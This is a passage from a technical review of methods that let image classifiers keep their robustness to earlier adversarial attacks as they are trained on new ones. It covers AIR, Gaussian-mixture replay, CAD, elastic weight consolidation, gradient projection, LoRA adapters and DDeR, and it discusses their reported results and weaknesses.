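After training on PGD and then FGSM, the AIR network was slightly more accurate on both attacks than the jointly trained network. Zhou and Hua suggest that the earlier attack acts as useful pre-training for the later one. Their joint training may also have been weak, since they report only one recipe and Dai and colleagues found large differences between joint recipes.

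AIR's PGD result overstates its robustness to stronger attacks. Under AutoAttack, the same kind of network kept 29.33% accuracy, compared with 34.71% for a network trained on PGD alone and 0.17% after naive fine-tuning.

Some of this gain may come from preventing catastrophic overfitting to FGSM, since adding noise is a known remedy for it. Zhou and Hua suggest that AIR makes the network's outputs smoother. But preventing this overfitting can't explain the gain in the sequence that ends with clean images, where AIR kept 29.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and naive fine-tuning left almost none. So AIR does preserve some of what the network learned earlier.

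When training moves from PGD to FGSM, a much simpler method protects PGD robustness almost as well as AIR. After PGD training, Zhou and Hua updated only the final fully connected layers and froze the rest of the network. This left 42.51% accuracy under PGD, half a point below AIR, but only 44.54% under FGSM. Freezing also fails when the first stage doesn't produce robust features. After clean training, updating only the last layers on PGD gave 30.90% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.14% for AIR.

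AIR falls short of joint training more often when the task is harder or the first stage uses a weaker attack. On CIFAR-10, after clean and then FGSM training, it was 9.37 points less accurate on clean images than joint training. On CIFAR-100, after FGSM and then PGD training, its accuracy under FGSM was 27.59%, compared with 35.27% for joint training. On Tiny-ImageNet, after PGD and then FGSM training, its accuracy under PGD was 21.07%, compared with 28.34% for joint training.

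In their ablation, Zhou and Hua remove parts of the method to see what each contributes, using a CIFAR-10 sequence that goes from harder to easier attacks. Each replay loss on its own improved accuracy on the earlier PGD attack, and the regularizer improved accuracy on both attacks. Accuracy on the new attack was lower than with naive fine-tuning. A useful control would be to train on the same noisy copies with their true labels and no old model, to separate the benefit of the old model's outputs from that of the extra image changes.

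Zhou and Hua also report that AIR's results can fluctuate during training, and advise monitoring training and choosing a better version of the model. This advice is hard to follow in the situation AIR is meant for, because a defender who no longer has the earlier attack can't measure accuracy on it. Testing with a standard attack such as AutoAttack would catch a collapse of ℓ∞ robustness, but not necessarily the loss of protection against a spatial attack.

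### Attacks that differ widely

The main AIR experiments use only clean images, FGSM and PGD. Both attacks search the same set of ℓ∞ perturbations, which is the most favorable case for a method that relies on old and new images being close together. Random changes to the new images may not resemble an earlier attack of a very different kind, such as StAdv or ReColor, and Zhou and Hua did not test AIR on either.

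Random noise differs from an attack even when the perturbation budgets are similar. In the linear model from the first section, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change the score by 96 times the average weight size, because all 3,072 changes push the score in the same direction. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 8/255, the changes mostly cancel out, so if all the weights have the same size, the score typically changes by only about 1.7 times that size. A noisy copy therefore rarely lands where an earlier attack would have moved the image. Matching the old model at many such points can still limit how sharply the new model's outputs change, but only around the images used for matching.

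The results on patches are partly consistent with the objection. When training went from patches to FGSM, AIR recovered only about a third of the patch accuracy that naive fine-tuning had lost relative to joint training. In the opposite order, it recovered most of the lost FGSM accuracy. In a sequence of PGD, FGSM, patches, AutoAttack examples and clean images, AIR's patch accuracy was 68.28%, compared with 61.24% for joint training. It was 48.32% when Zhou and Hua reversed that sequence.

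These results don't show a simple relationship between how much the attacks differ and how well AIR works. AIR also erases random parts of its copies, which may make them resemble patched images, although the erased areas aren't adversarial.

### Few-shot training with Gaussian-mixture replay

AIR still needs enough images for full adversarial training on the new attack. In *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a defender who has only a few examples of each new attack, usually ten per class, and can't return to earlier ones. Their main baseline is SSEAT, the method described by Wang and colleagues that keeps a buffer of stored examples, and several of them also helped develop it.

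*Robustness Under Data Scarcity* combines pre-training, replay of synthetic features and a way of balancing the earlier attacks. The formulas below come from an online summary that appears to be machine-generated, so some details may differ from the paper.

During pre-training on clean images, a margin loss pushes the images away from the boundaries between classes. If $z_y(x)$ is the logit of the correct class, the margin and the loss are

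$$\varphi(x)=z_y(x)-\max_{y'\ne y}z_{y'}(x),\qquad L_{margin}(x)=-\min_{\hat{x}:\,\varphi(\hat{x})=0}\|\hat{x}-x\|_p.$$

A cat image with logits of 5.0 for cat and 3.2 for dog has a margin of 1.8 if no other class scores above 3.2. The margin is zero on the boundary, where the two classes tie. Training uses gradient steps to find the boundary point nearest the image, and lowering the loss moves that point farther away. Like adversarial training, this makes the smallest successful perturbation larger, so the model already has some robustness before the first new attack.

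The replay component stores information about features instead of images:

1. After training on an attack, run its few examples through the network and record the features just before the final layer.
2. For each class, describe these features with a Gaussian mixture model, which represents a distribution as several bell-shaped clusters. Each cluster l has a weight $\pi(l)$, a mean $p(l)$ and a covariance $\Sigma(l)$, which describes its spread. The paper uses four clusters.
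3. Delete the images and keep the mixtures.
4. During later updates, create synthetic features by adding noise to the cluster means, and train the final layer to assign them to the correct class.

The formula for a synthetic feature is

$$\tilde{p}(l)=p(l)+e\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma(l))/d},$$

where e is random noise and d is the number of features. The expression under the root is the average variance across all features. If a cluster has a variance of 4 for one feature and 0.04 for another, both get noise with a variance of 2.02. Adding noise this way keeps the overall size of a cluster but loses its shape, even though the mixture stores a separate variance for each feature.

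Wang and colleagues tested whether the mixtures describe adversarial features better than a single Gaussian. They created ten adversarial examples per class with each attack and measured how far their features were from synthetic ones. In *Supplementary Materials for “Robustness Under Data Scarcity”*, they report these distances:

| Attack | Single Gaussian | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.42 | 0.87 |
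| PGD | 1.55 | 0.92 |
| CW | 1.68 | 1.01 |
| AutoAttack | 1.74 | 1.05 |

The mixture is about 40% closer in every case. But four clusters have much more freedom than one to fit ten examples, and each describes only two or three examples on average. The comparison is convincing only if the distance was measured on examples that weren't used to fit the mixture, and the supplement doesn't make this clear. The comparison also doesn't show how much the better fit contributes to accuracy. The summary reports that mixture replay worked better than replaying randomly chosen stored examples, but gives no exact figures.

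A mixture that fits well can also become outdated. The synthetic features train only the final layer, so if later updates change the earlier layers, an old adversarial image will produce different features from those the mixture was fitted to. The final layer may then correctly classify synthetic features that no longer correspond to any real image.

Methods that freeze the network avoid feature drift, but *Resurrecting Old Classes* (2024) keeps updating the network as it learns new classes. To measure the drift, it applies targeted attacks to new images until the old network's features for them resemble those of an old class, then compares the old and new networks' features for these images. A defender could try something similar for old attacks, although features that resemble the average for cat images attacked with PGD may not reproduce everything that made those images hard to classify.

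### Balancing the earlier attacks

The remaining component adjusts how much each earlier attack influences an update. If the model has replay losses $L_1,\dots,L_n$ on n earlier attacks, with mean $\bar{L}$, the gradient in the summary gives attack i the weight

$$1-\frac{2\lambda_2}{n}\big(L_i-\bar{L}\big).$$

With $\lambda_2=0.1$ and losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 2.0, the weights are about 1.03, 1.03 and 0.93, so an attack with an unusually high loss has less influence. Wang and colleagues want to stop one attack from dominating the update, but this can also reduce training on the attack that the model is forgetting fastest. Error-weighted sampling instead gives more influence to attacks with high error. It seems the safer choice for a defender who cares about the worst attack, though the small differences between the weights here may matter little in practice.

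### Results with few examples

In the longest experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model on ten attacks in sequence, using ImageNet with ten examples per class. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, PGD, Square Attack, BruSLeAttack, MCG, DIM, CW, AutoAttack and DeepFool. BIM and DIM are variants of the iterative gradient attack. After the last stage, the new method's accuracy on the ten attacks ranged from 24.91% to 28.33%.

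| Method | Average over ten attacks | Lowest accuracy | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 20.78 | 18.35 | 42.57 |
| SSEAT | 21.48 | 19.81 | 40.16 |
| LBGAT | 22.08 | 19.47 | 43.06 |
| Few-shot method | 26.53 | 24.91 | 50.26 |

LBGAT, an existing adversarial training method, had the highest average of the baselines. The new method improved on it by 4.45 points under attack and 7.20 points on unaltered images. The new method's average accuracy under attack was about 53% of its accuracy on unaltered images, nearly the same ratio as for SSEAT. Much of its advantage over SSEAT may therefore come from classifying more images correctly in general. The table doesn't include a jointly trained model for comparison or the accuracy just after each stage, so it doesn't show how much the model forgot.

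Wang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of pre-training and replay by giving SSEAT the same margin pre-training, along with image blending. On a shorter sequence of five attacks, the new method was still 2.38 points more accurate on average under attack and 11.39 points more accurate on unaltered images. So replay and balancing probably help, but the improvement in robustness is modest.

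Another experiment suggests that the model gets much of its robustness before the updates. Each stage used at most ten examples from each of ten randomly chosen classes, or up to 100 images, compared with 10,000 in the standard setting. Accuracy under PGD fell only from 33.53% to 26.58%, although the model saw new adversarial examples for just 1% of the classes at each stage. Robustness from pre-training could explain the small drop, and so could test images that no longer target the final model.

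The order of the attacks had little effect in the experiments. Changing it from FGSM, PGD, CW, AutoAttack, DeepFool to CW, DeepFool, FGSM, AutoAttack, PGD changed the final accuracy on each attack by at most 1.63 points, and clean accuracy by 2.33 points. FGSM accuracy fell from 42.71% to 41.08%, while PGD accuracy rose from 33.53% to 34.82%. These are two orders of fairly similar attacks, so the results are weak evidence about a sequence that includes spatial or color attacks.

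The summary also lists a "union" accuracy of 28.24% after training on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, compared with 24.09% for SSEAT. Here "union" means the lowest of the accuracies on the three attacks, so union accuracy as defined earlier may be lower. Total computation is practically the same, at 1,231.2 quadrillion operations compared with 1,232.4 for SSEAT.

### Continual Adversarial Defense

The methods so far update a single classifier that must handle both clean and attacked images. Wang, Ling and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Adversarial Defense*, leave the original classifier unchanged and put a separate defense model beside it. They require the system, called CAD, to meet four principles:

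1. It must adapt to new attacks without catastrophic forgetting.
2. It must adapt from a few examples, because waiting for more means more successful attacks.
3. It must use little memory as attacks accumulate.
4. It must classify both clean and adversarial images accurately.

CAD assumes a gray-box attacker, who knows the original classifier's architecture and training data but doesn't know about the defense. The defender gathers labeled adversarial images from web crawlers, security staff and users, so an update can start without the attack's code.

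CAD first trains its defense model on PGD examples for 100 epochs. During this stage, it reserves outputs for future attacks, groups each class's features more tightly, and uses blends of features from different classes as stand-ins for future classes. These steps leave more room for later attacks and reduce overfitting when only a few examples are available.

CAD then gives each combination of class and attack its own output. On CIFAR-10, "cat" is class 3, counting from 0. A cat image perturbed by the stage 2 attack gets the label 3 + 10 × 2 = 23. If the model predicts class 23, the remainder after dividing by 10 is 3, so the final answer is still "cat". After eight new attacks, the classifier has 90 outputs for ten real classes.

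For each new attack, the defender starts with ten examples per class and removes those that the defense model already classifies correctly. The defender then trains the model's new outputs on the rest for four epochs, keeping the layers that extract features frozen.

To protect earlier attacks, CAD stores a prototype for each class under each attack, which is the average of its feature vectors. The training loss is

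$$L=L_{ce}(\text{new examples})+\lambda L_{ce}(\text{stored prototypes}),\qquad \lambda=0.5.$$

Both terms are ordinary classification losses. The feature extractor is frozen, so the prototypes don't become outdated through drift, as Gaussian mixtures can. But the defense model can't learn new features for an attack that the frozen layers handle badly.

A small four-layer network sets the weights for combining the logits of the original classifier and the defense model. Ideally, it gives more weight to the original classifier on clean images and to the defense model on attacked ones. CAD trains this network in the first stage on images with artificial perturbations so that it doesn't depend on one known attack.

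### CAD's results and the saturation claim

On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, CAD was exposed to PGD and then eight other ℓ∞ attacks. Its accuracy on each attack, measured at the stage when that attack appeared, was between 81.9% and 83.7%. Averaged over the attacks, this was 11.9 points above the best adversarially trained baseline and 5.7 points above the best purification method, which tries to remove perturbations before classification. CAD's accuracy on clean images was 88.1%, compared with 89.8% for the original classifier. These figures don't measure forgetting because they omit CAD's later accuracy on the earlier attacks.

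The CIFAR-10 experiment is more informative because it averages accuracy over all the attacks encountered so far. CAD started at 94.5% on PGD and fell to 78.2% after nine attacks from four norms, while the best few-shot continual learning baseline ended at 75.3%. A version with no limits on memory or examples, which trains a separate defense model for each attack, stayed at 95.2%. The 17-point difference between this version and CAD comes from CAD's shared frozen features and small training sets.

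The ablation on four of these attacks shows which parts matter most:

| Version | Average accuracy on the four attacks | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Complete CAD | 85.3 | 95.8 |
| Without reserved space for future attacks | 71.8 | 95.8 |
| Without prototypes | 78.5 | 95.8 |
| Without the original classifier | 85.3 | 55.9 |

Removing the prototypes lowered robustness by 6.8 points, so they help protect against earlier attacks. Preparing the feature space before training on any new attack had twice the effect. Most of the accuracy on clean images comes from the original classifier.

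Wang and colleagues also claim that CAD's performance levels off as attacks accumulate, so it might eventually resist new ones without further updates. To test this, they used synthetic perturbations to simulate a long sequence of attacks and measured accuracy on four ℓ∞ attacks that CAD had never trained on. Average accuracy rose from 71.9% at the start to 80.2% after 10 stages, 86.1% after 20, 88.7% after 30 and 88.8% after 40.

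This is reasonable evidence that accuracy stops rising on that test, but all four test attacks are variants of the same iterative search for ℓ∞ perturbations. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with more varied attacks, average accuracy still fell from 82.8% to 78.2% when the last attack was added. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that too few real attacks exist to determine where performance would level off. The results don't suggest that a defender who has seen 30 ℓ∞ attacks could skip updating for a new spatial attack.

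The accuracy figures also depend on the gray-box assumption. The attacker computes every adversarial image against the original classifier, which never changes, so the attacks don't adapt to CAD's updates. An attacker who discovered the defense could target all three networks together, for example by making the small weighting network treat an attacked image as clean. CAD would then rely mostly on the original classifier, which had 0.2% accuracy under PGD on ImageNet-100.

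Wang and colleagues, who developed CAD, argue that AIR's accuracy on both clean and adversarial images is too low for real deployment. Zhou and Hua, who developed AIR, reply that the CAD experiments ignore the order and strength of the attacks. The accuracies reported for the two methods aren't directly comparable, because AIR's main tests use a white-box attacker, while CAD's use an attacker that doesn't know about the defense.

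### What the three methods store and assume

| | AIR | Few-shot method | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept from earlier stages | The old model, during the update | Four Gaussian clusters per class and attack | One average feature vector per class and attack |
| Needed for a new attack | Labeled images and a way to attack them during training | About ten labeled adversarial examples per class | About ten labeled adversarial examples per class |
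| Main assumption | Old and new attacks produce similar images | Stored features still match the network | The frozen features suit new attacks, and the attacker doesn't know the defense |
| Storage as attacks accumulate | Stays the same | Grows | Grows |

A ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes has 2,048 features before its final layer. If each number takes four bytes, CAD would need about 8 megabytes of storage for each new attack, and the Gaussian mixtures would need about 66 megabytes, because each of the four clusters per class has a mean and a variance for every feature. After two attacks, the mixtures would take up more space than the network's weights, which need about 100 megabytes. AIR needs one extra copy of those weights during the update and can delete it afterward.

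The mixture of four clusters for each class contains 16,388 numbers, while ten feature vectors contain 20,480, so a defender could keep the actual features for only a quarter more storage. The mixtures save much more space compared with storing ten uncompressed images per class, which would take about 1.5 gigabytes per attack. Deleting the images may also help with privacy, although a cluster fitted to a single image has that image's features as its mean.

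Recording how features vary together would use far more space. A full covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct numbers, or roughly 8 megabytes per cluster. *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (2025) raises this storage problem for models that learn new classes, and reports that compressing the matrices saves space without reducing performance.

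The choice of method depends mostly on what the defender still has. AIR suits a defender who can run the new attack but has lost the old one, especially if both make small changes to pixel values. A defender with only a few captured examples of each attack can save prototypes or mixtures from the start. CAD is reasonable when attackers can't learn about or test the defense, which is hard to guarantee for a public service. A defender who still has the code for every earlier attack and the original training images has little reason to use any of these methods, since they can regenerate the attacks and replay them without relying on the methods' assumptions.

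## Protecting weights or adding new ones

A defender can preserve earlier robustness by restricting changes to the weights, whereas replay lets every weight change and relies on training examples. The defender can keep the important weights close to their earlier values, freeze most of the network, or leave the old weights unchanged and add new ones for each attack. None of these methods needs the earlier images during the update, but some need measurements that the defender took while it still had those images.

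### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, start from the fact that many different settings of a large network's weights solve a task equally well. Some setting that works for a new task therefore probably lies close to the one that worked for the old task. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), searches for it by adding a penalty to the loss on the new task:

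$$L(\theta)=L_{new}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2.$$

Here θ* is the weights at the end of the earlier stage, λ sets how much the old task matters, and $F_i$ estimates how much the old behavior depends on weight i. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that anchor the weights to their old values, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more.

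$F_i$ comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the network's output probabilities respond to a small change in each weight. Near a minimum of the loss, this matrix matches the second derivatives, so the penalty approximates how much the old loss would rise if the weights moved. EWC ignores the off-diagonal entries because there are far too many to store. The defender keeps only two numbers per weight, its old value and its importance, $F_i$.

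### Estimating importance on adversarial inputs

To protect robustness, the defender has to compute the Fisher values on attacked images, before it loses access to the attack:

1. Run the attack against the finished model on a sample of training images.
2. For each attacked image, compute the gradient of the log probability of a class with respect to every weight.
3. Square the gradients, and average the squares over the images.
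4. Save the averages and a copy of the weights. The images can now go.

Step 2 leaves open which class to use. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares the options. The exact method uses every class, weighted by the probability the model gives it. A common shortcut, the empirical Fisher, uses only the true label. Popular software libraries speed this up by summing the gradients over a whole batch before squaring them.

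Suppose a model has two weights, both equal to 1.0 after the first stage, and there are two attacked images. The gradients for weight 1 are 1.4 and −0.2, and those for weight 2 are 0.3 and −0.4. The averages of the squared gradients are $F_1=1.0$ and $F_2=0.125$, so weight 1 is eight times as important. If the defender sums the gradients before squaring, the results are 1.44 and 0.01, and weight 1 appears 144 times as important because the gradients for weight 2 nearly cancel.

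Suppose the loss on the new attack is $\tfrac12(\theta_1+\theta_2-4)^2$, which is zero whenever the two weights add up to 4. The table compares three updates with λ = 1. The "equal penalty" gives both weights the average importance, 0.5625. The last column estimates the harm to the old task using the correct Fisher values.

| Update | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Loss on new attack | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
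| Naive fine-tuning | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Equal penalty | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| EWC | 1.20 | 2.60 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) moves the weight that matters less, and it does better on both attacks than an equal penalty on every weight. This agrees with what Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw when they trained networks on MNIST digits with shuffled pixels. An equal penalty reduced forgetting, but the network could no longer learn the new task properly.

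Van de Ven tested the Fisher variants on CIFAR-10, divided into five tasks of two classes each, without any attacks. Accuracy was 69.53% with no protection, 84.91% with the exact method and 83.38% with the batched shortcut. The exact method reached 84.57% with only 500 images per task, so a defender with limited time would do better to use fewer images than a less exact formula. The best value of λ varied much more than the accuracy. On MNIST, the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one, so a λ copied from another paper may give almost no protection.

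### EWC on sequences of attacks

Zhou and Hua combined EWC with adversarial training in the two-stage sequences described earlier. Each cell below gives accuracy on the first task and then on the second, both measured after the second stage. The "frozen features" column is a baseline discussed later.

| Sequence | Naive | EWC | Frozen features | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD then FGSM | 2.56 / 96.96 | 94.77 / 96.90 | 95.23 / 97.93 | 94.29 / 96.72 |
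| MNIST, clean then PGD | 94.22 / 90.01 | 97.35 / 87.32 | 12.72 / 11.35 | 99.35 / 95.44 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD then FGSM | 17.14 / 60.24 | 24.44 / 45.18 | 42.51 / 44.54 | 42.56 / 49.81 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD then clean | 15.19 / 83.59 | 30.25 / 61.70 | 45.54 / 75.02 | 44.86 / 72.58 |
| CIFAR-10, clean then PGD | 71.09 / 45.52 | 69.38 / 41.46 | 40.04 / 30.90 | 72.58 / 44.86 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM then PGD | 34.90 / 35.21 | 48.63 / 40.53 | 52.85 / 24.88 | 49.81 / 42.56 |

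On MNIST, EWC almost completely prevented the loss of PGD robustness without lowering accuracy on FGSM. On CIFAR-10, it recovered only 7.30 of the 25.42 points between naive fine-tuning and joint training, and it finished 4.63 points below joint training on FGSM. When training ended with clean images, EWC again fell short on both measures, with 30.25% accuracy under PGD and 61.70% on clean images, compared with 72.58% on clean images for joint training. It did much better when PGD came last, finishing within about two points of joint training on both attacks.

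### Why EWC may fail on CIFAR-10

Zhou and Hua don't explain the gap between the two datasets, and in the main paper they don't describe how they estimated the Fisher values or chose λ. The explanations that follow are inferences.

A badly chosen λ is unlikely to be the only cause. A larger λ would have preserved more PGD robustness but left the network even further behind on the new attack. Poor importance estimates are a better explanation, since the equal penalty in the two-weight example was worse on both attacks.

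*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) points out that the importance estimates go wrong when the model is correct and confident, because the gradient then shrinks toward zero. If the model gives the right class a probability of 0.6, the squared error that enters the Fisher value is 0.16. At a probability of 0.99 it is 0.0001, and the weights behind that answer get almost no protection. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) traces the problem more generally to the scale of the gradient at the network's output, and removes that scale from the importance estimate. But this weakness should do more harm on MNIST, where EWC works, because the network there resists PGD well and is presumably confident.

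The reverse problem may occur on CIFAR-10, where a robust network still misclassifies many attacked images. With the empirical Fisher and two classes, an image whose true class gets a probability of 0.1 contributes 0.81 to the estimate, while one whose true class gets 0.9 contributes 0.01. EWC would then mostly protect the weights that produce wrong answers. The exact Fisher gives both images 0.09. If the loss remains high, the weights also may not be near a minimum, where EWC's quadratic approximation holds.

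With adversarial images, the penalty also tends to underestimate the harm of moving a weight, because the Fisher values are computed from images that an attacker made for the old weights. An attacker who starts again after the update will find more damaging ones. This happens on MNIST too, but the network has more room for error there.

Ru and colleagues found a similar difference between datasets when the tasks changed but the attack stayed the same. They combined EWC with a defense that penalizes steep changes in the loss as the input changes. On ten versions of MNIST with shuffled pixels, average accuracy under AutoAttack was 39.4% with EWC and 14.1% without it. On CIFAR-100 divided into ten tasks, it was 12.6% with EWC and 10.3% without it. They suspect the two penalties push the weights in conflicting directions.

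A developer could help determine whether poor importance estimates are causing the forgetting by computing the exact Fisher values on about 500 attacked images and trying penalty strengths λ across several orders of magnitude. If no λ gives robustness close to that of joint training on both attacks, better importance estimates won't make the quadratic penalty work.

### Freezing the features

Zhou and Hua's feature-extraction baseline, the simple method compared with AIR earlier, updates only the final layers after the first stage. The earlier layers stay frozen, so an attacker can distort their features no more than before, and the network can lose robustness only through changes to the final layers.

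After training on PGD and then FGSM on CIFAR-10, the frozen network matched joint training's accuracy under PGD but was 5.27 points lower under FGSM. In the three-stage sequence of PGD, FGSM and clean images, the frozen network ended with accuracies of 44.42% under PGD, 53.63% under FGSM and 73.77% on clean images. Joint training reached 44.36%, 51.35% and 70.62%, and EWC kept only 27.32% under PGD. A network with good PGD features apparently needs little more than a new final layer to handle FGSM and clean images.

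The baseline's weakness after clean training, noted earlier for CIFAR-10, is more extreme on MNIST, where PGD training of the final layers left 11.35% accuracy under PGD. Exactly 1,135 of the 10,000 MNIST test images show the digit 1, so the network probably classified every attacked image as a 1. Its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 12.72%, so the update also destroyed what the network had learned from clean training. Starting from FGSM training doesn't solve the problem, since the frozen CIFAR-10 network then reached 24.88% under PGD, compared with 42.56% for joint training.

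PGD, FGSM and clean images all lie within the same ℓ∞ limits, so features trained on PGD already cover everything that comes later. These runs don't show whether a new final layer would be enough after a spatial attack such as StAdv.

### Projecting updates away from earlier directions

Gradient projection forbids certain weight changes rather than just discouraging them, as EWC does. As described in the first section, a layer's outputs on earlier inputs stay the same if the weight update has no component along those inputs. Double Gradient Projection, a method by Ru and colleagues, also requires that the update not change the gradient of the network's output with respect to the input, because a defense that made this gradient small would otherwise lose its effect.

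After each task, the method collects the inputs to every layer and the gradients of those inputs with respect to the original image. It uses singular value decomposition to find the few directions along which these inputs and gradients vary most, then removes the components of later updates along those directions. For example, if earlier data occupy the first two of three directions and the new gradient is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the layer changes only by a multiple of (0, 0, 0.1).

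On the shuffled MNIST tasks, this method kept 81.6% average accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.4% for an earlier projection method that stabilizes only the outputs. On the divided CIFAR-100, the lead was smaller (36.6% against 34.4%), and accuracy on unaltered images was lower (48.0% against 53.7%) because the extra condition limits what the model can learn.

Four things would have to change before a defender could use the method on a sequence of attacks:

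- Each task in these experiments has its own first layer, because freezing a shared one seriously reduced the network's ability to learn. An attacked image arrives without a label for its attack, so the network couldn't tell which first layer to use.
- Old and new attacks alter the same pictures, and their inputs to each layer probably lie in nearly the same directions. In a linear layer, the weight gradient is a combination of the inputs, so the projection could remove most of what the network needs to learn the new attack.
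- Stabilizing the gradient with respect to pixel values protects against small changes to those values. For StAdv, the defender would have to stabilize the response to moving pixels instead.
- The AutoAttack budget on CIFAR-100 was 2/255, a quarter of the usual one. Ru and colleagues chose smaller budgets because at typical ones every method, including theirs, lost much of its robustness after two or three new tasks.

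### One adapter per attack

A defender can also freeze the trained weights and learn a small correction to them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) replaces a weight matrix W with W + AB and trains only the narrow matrices A and B. Rank-16 adapters for a 768-by-768 matrix have 24,576 entries, compared with 589,824 in the matrix itself.

Neddo, Atindama and colleagues (2025), in *Elytra*, use such adapters as security patches for vision transformers that classify 21 kinds of traffic sign. They train one adapter for each of five attacks: FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack, and square and circular patches. When they trained the adapters separately and merged all five, a ViT-B/16 classified only 59.30% of unaltered images correctly, down from 97.74% without any adapter. When they trained the adapters in sequence, freezing the earlier ones each time, accuracy was at least 98% under every attack. When they reversed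 the order, so that circular patches came last, accuracy under AutoAttack was still 98.24%. This is a fair sign that the network kept its earlier robustness, because an adapter trained only on circular patches gives just 77.50% under AutoAttack.

However, Neddo and colleagues generated the training attacks against the original model, and they don't describe testing the patched model on attacks generated against it. Their test attack was probably weak too, because the undefended network still classified 73.65% of images correctly under AutoAttack, where an undefended network usually scores near zero. Even with the earlier adapters frozen, a new adapter can change the response to an old attack, because every input passes through all of them.

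### DDeR and its router

To prevent this interference, a network can use different modules for different inputs. Wang and colleagues, the group behind the vision-transformer study described earlier, do this in a system called DDeR. It classifies an image in four steps:

1. A frozen copy of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, extracts features from the image.
2. A small component, the sentinel, compares the image features with a learned text description of each training stage and picks the stage that fits best.
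3. Each stage has its own router, a single layer that scores a shared pool of experts. The experts are LoRA modules. The router keeps the k highest scores and turns them into proportions that add up to one.
4. The network adds up the outputs of the chosen experts in those proportions.

If a router gives four experts scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 and keeps the top two, the first expert gets 73% of the weight and the second 27%.

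For each new attack, DDeR adds a router and updates the experts. It then averages the old and new weights of the most active experts equally, so a weight that went from 0.8 to 0.2 ends at 0.5. If training starts from the old weights, this halves every change to those experts regardless of its importance, much like the equal penalty in the two-weight example. Because the experts are shared, an old router can still send inputs to experts whose weights have changed.

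The sentinel is also prone to forgetting, because it is trained on only one attack at each stage. Wang and colleagues therefore save the mean and covariance of the image features from every earlier stage, and use them to generate synthetic features while training the sentinel.

DDeR was compared with SSEAT, the replay method that stores old examples, on 1,000-class ImageNet. The figures are accuracies after training on five attacks in the order shown.

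| Method | FGSM | PGD | CW | AutoAttack | DeepFool | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSEAT | 56.84 | 57.36 | 58.75 | 59.41 | 59.07 | 61.01 |
| DDeR | 68.56 | 67.38 | 68.53 | 68.49 | 69.79 | 70.34 |

DDeR led by 9 to 12 points here and by 5 to 8 points on a sequence of seven attacks. On a sequence of ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, its lowest accuracy was 38.21%, only 1.27 points above SSEAT's. DDeR trains about 58,000 parameters, while SSEAT trains 83 million. Some of DDeR's lead may come from CLIP's pre-training, since Wang and colleagues say that the competing methods use the same ViT-B/16 architecture but not whether they use the same pre-training.

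The ablation adds the components one at a time:

| Version | Average over the five attacks | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| Continual training only | 50.58 | 49.33 |
| With experts and a shared router | 56.81 | 54.46 |
| With experts and synthetic features | 58.29 | 56.17 |
| With experts and the sentinel | 65.48 | 66.46 |
| Complete DDeR | 68.55 | 70.34 |

The sentinel gives the largest gain, 8.67 points under attack and 12.00 on unaltered images. The ablation doesn't separately test averaging the old and new expert weights, so the effect of averaging is unknown.

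The attacked images were probably not generated against the final system, as with the baseline's ImageNet results discussed earlier. DDeR loses only 3 points of accuracy to 20-step PGD at 8/255, while the robust vision transformer that Croce and Hein tested on ImageNet had 41.7% accuracy at half that budget.

### Attacking the choice of router

DDeR's accuracy depends heavily on the sentinel, so an attacker has good reason to mislead it. The main experiments use only standard attacks, none of which target the router choice. An attacker who knows the weights could look for a perturbation that makes the sentinel choose the wrong router and the chosen experts give the wrong answer. Even without such a search, a mixture of two attacks could cause errors because it may not match any stored stage.

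Wrong routing may do limited damage, because all routers use the same experts. The version with one shared router still averaged 56.81% under attack. But those attacks didn't target the sentinel, so the figure could be lower against attacks that do.

A proper test would attack the whole system once for each router. A system trained on clean images and then on five attacks has six routers, so each image needs six searches. Each search raises the classification loss while pushing the sentinel toward one router, and the image counts as robust only if it survives all six. Choosing a router and keeping the top k experts are discrete steps with no useful gradient, so the attacker should replace them with smooth approximations during the search and check the results on the real system. The evaluator should also run Square Attack, which needs no gradients. If it finds failures that the gradient search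 misses, the gradient search is too weak to support a claim of robustness.

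## Penalizing changes in outputs and features

A developer can limit how much the network's behavior changes instead of restricting its weights. A consistency penalty does this by adding a term to the training loss that grows as two sets of outputs or features drift apart. Some of these penalties compare the model in training with a saved copy of the old model on the same image. Others compare one model's outputs on an attacked image with its outputs on the clean original, without using the old model.

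Penalizing differences from the old model, or changes caused by an attack, is not enough alone. A model that copies the old one exactly keeps its robustness to earlier attacks, but also its weakness to the new one. If a model gives every image the same scores, no attack can change them, but it classifies only a tenth of CIFAR-10 correctly. Training therefore keeps the usual classification loss, and the developer has to choose a weight for the penalty.

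### Copying the old model's outputs

Researchers use the word distillation for training one network to reproduce another's outputs. During an update, the old model supplies the outputs to reproduce. Zhou and Hua write the loss in a general form:

$$L=L_{AT}+D\big(f_{w_{t-1}}(X'),\,f_{w_t}(X')\big).$$

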